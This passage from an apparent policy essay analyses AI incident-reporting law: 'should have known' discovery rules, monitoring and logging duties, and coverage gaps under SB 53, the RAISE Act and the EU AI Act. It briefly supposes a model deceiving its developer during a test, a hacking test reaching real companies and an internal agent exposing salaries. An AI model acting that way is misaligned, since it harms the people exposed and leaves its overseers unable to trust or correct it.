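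A legal deadline can also run from the date a company *should* have known about a fault, as it already does for US health data. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a healthcare organisation is treated as discovering a data breach on the first day it knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of almost any employee counts, apart from the person who committed the breach. Applying that rule to AI companies would also settle the question about OpenAI's separate teams.

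Under this rule, the company in the example could no longer delay its deadline by leaving its logs unread. If a reasonable monitor would have found the fault on day 3, the 15-day deadline would expire on day 18, and a report on day 105 would be 87 days late.

Under a "should have known" rule, it is hard to decide what a reasonable monitor would have found, because practitioners don't yet agree on how to monitor AI systems and almost any fault looks obvious to someone who already knows where it is. A regulator also needs records to establish when the evidence first appeared, so a company that kept none could escape the rule. The rule therefore needs an accompanying duty to log and retain records, and perhaps a presumption against a company that failed to keep logs the law required.

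Such a rule could also lead to too many reports. A company that fears being judged in hindsight may send the regulator every weak alert, and most would be false alarms because serious faults are rare. It would help to require a report only when a company reasonably believes there is a fault, and to lower penalties for companies that find a fault through their own monitoring and report it promptly. A duty to monitor seems the best place to start, because a regulator can check compliance before anything goes wrong.

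### What falls outside

Most deployed AI systems fall outside all these reporting duties. The shop's refund agent isn't high-risk under EU law, and the shop doesn't develop frontier models or run driverless cars. Other laws may still apply, such as consumer law if the agent misleads customers, or the EU's data-protection rules if it leaks their addresses. But the shop could give out the wrong refund period for a year without having to report an AI incident. A gradual loss of quality, like the one Claude's users noticed in 2025, wouldn't have to be reported as an AI incident either.

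SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly cover internal use. Both apply to incidents involving a developer's internal use of its own frontier models, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. But developers must publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others. The laws exclude far more incidents for falling below their severity thresholds than for happening inside the company. For example, an internal agent could expose every employee's salary without meeting any of the four definitions.

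The EU AI Act applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). So a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use can have duties under the Act. A bank, for example, can't avoid them by building its own loan agent. But an internal coding agent or research assistant usually has no high-risk purpose.

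Evaluation runs have the weakest coverage. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A hacking test that reaches real companies by mistake doesn't fit the real-world exception well, because its designers meant it to stay in a simulated environment. The exclusion doesn't clearly cover tests of a model already on the market. In California and New York, the fourth definition leaves out deception in a test designed to elicit it, but might include a model deceiving its developer during a test designed to measure hacking. By contrast, NHTSA explicitly includes prototypes once they drive on public roads, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting a crash by calling the drive a test.

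Even a required report may not show how long the fault went undetected. Both state laws require the reporting form to include the date of the incident, but not the date of discovery. If a Californian report arrives 105 days after the incident and the developer met the deadline, officials can infer that the developer discovered the incident between day 90 and day 105. But if a fault continued for months, the "date of the incident" could mean its first day, its worst day or its last. Adding the dates of onset and discovery to the form would fix this. Individual reports are exempt from public-records laws, but California must publish anonymised totals from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, and those could include the typical delay.
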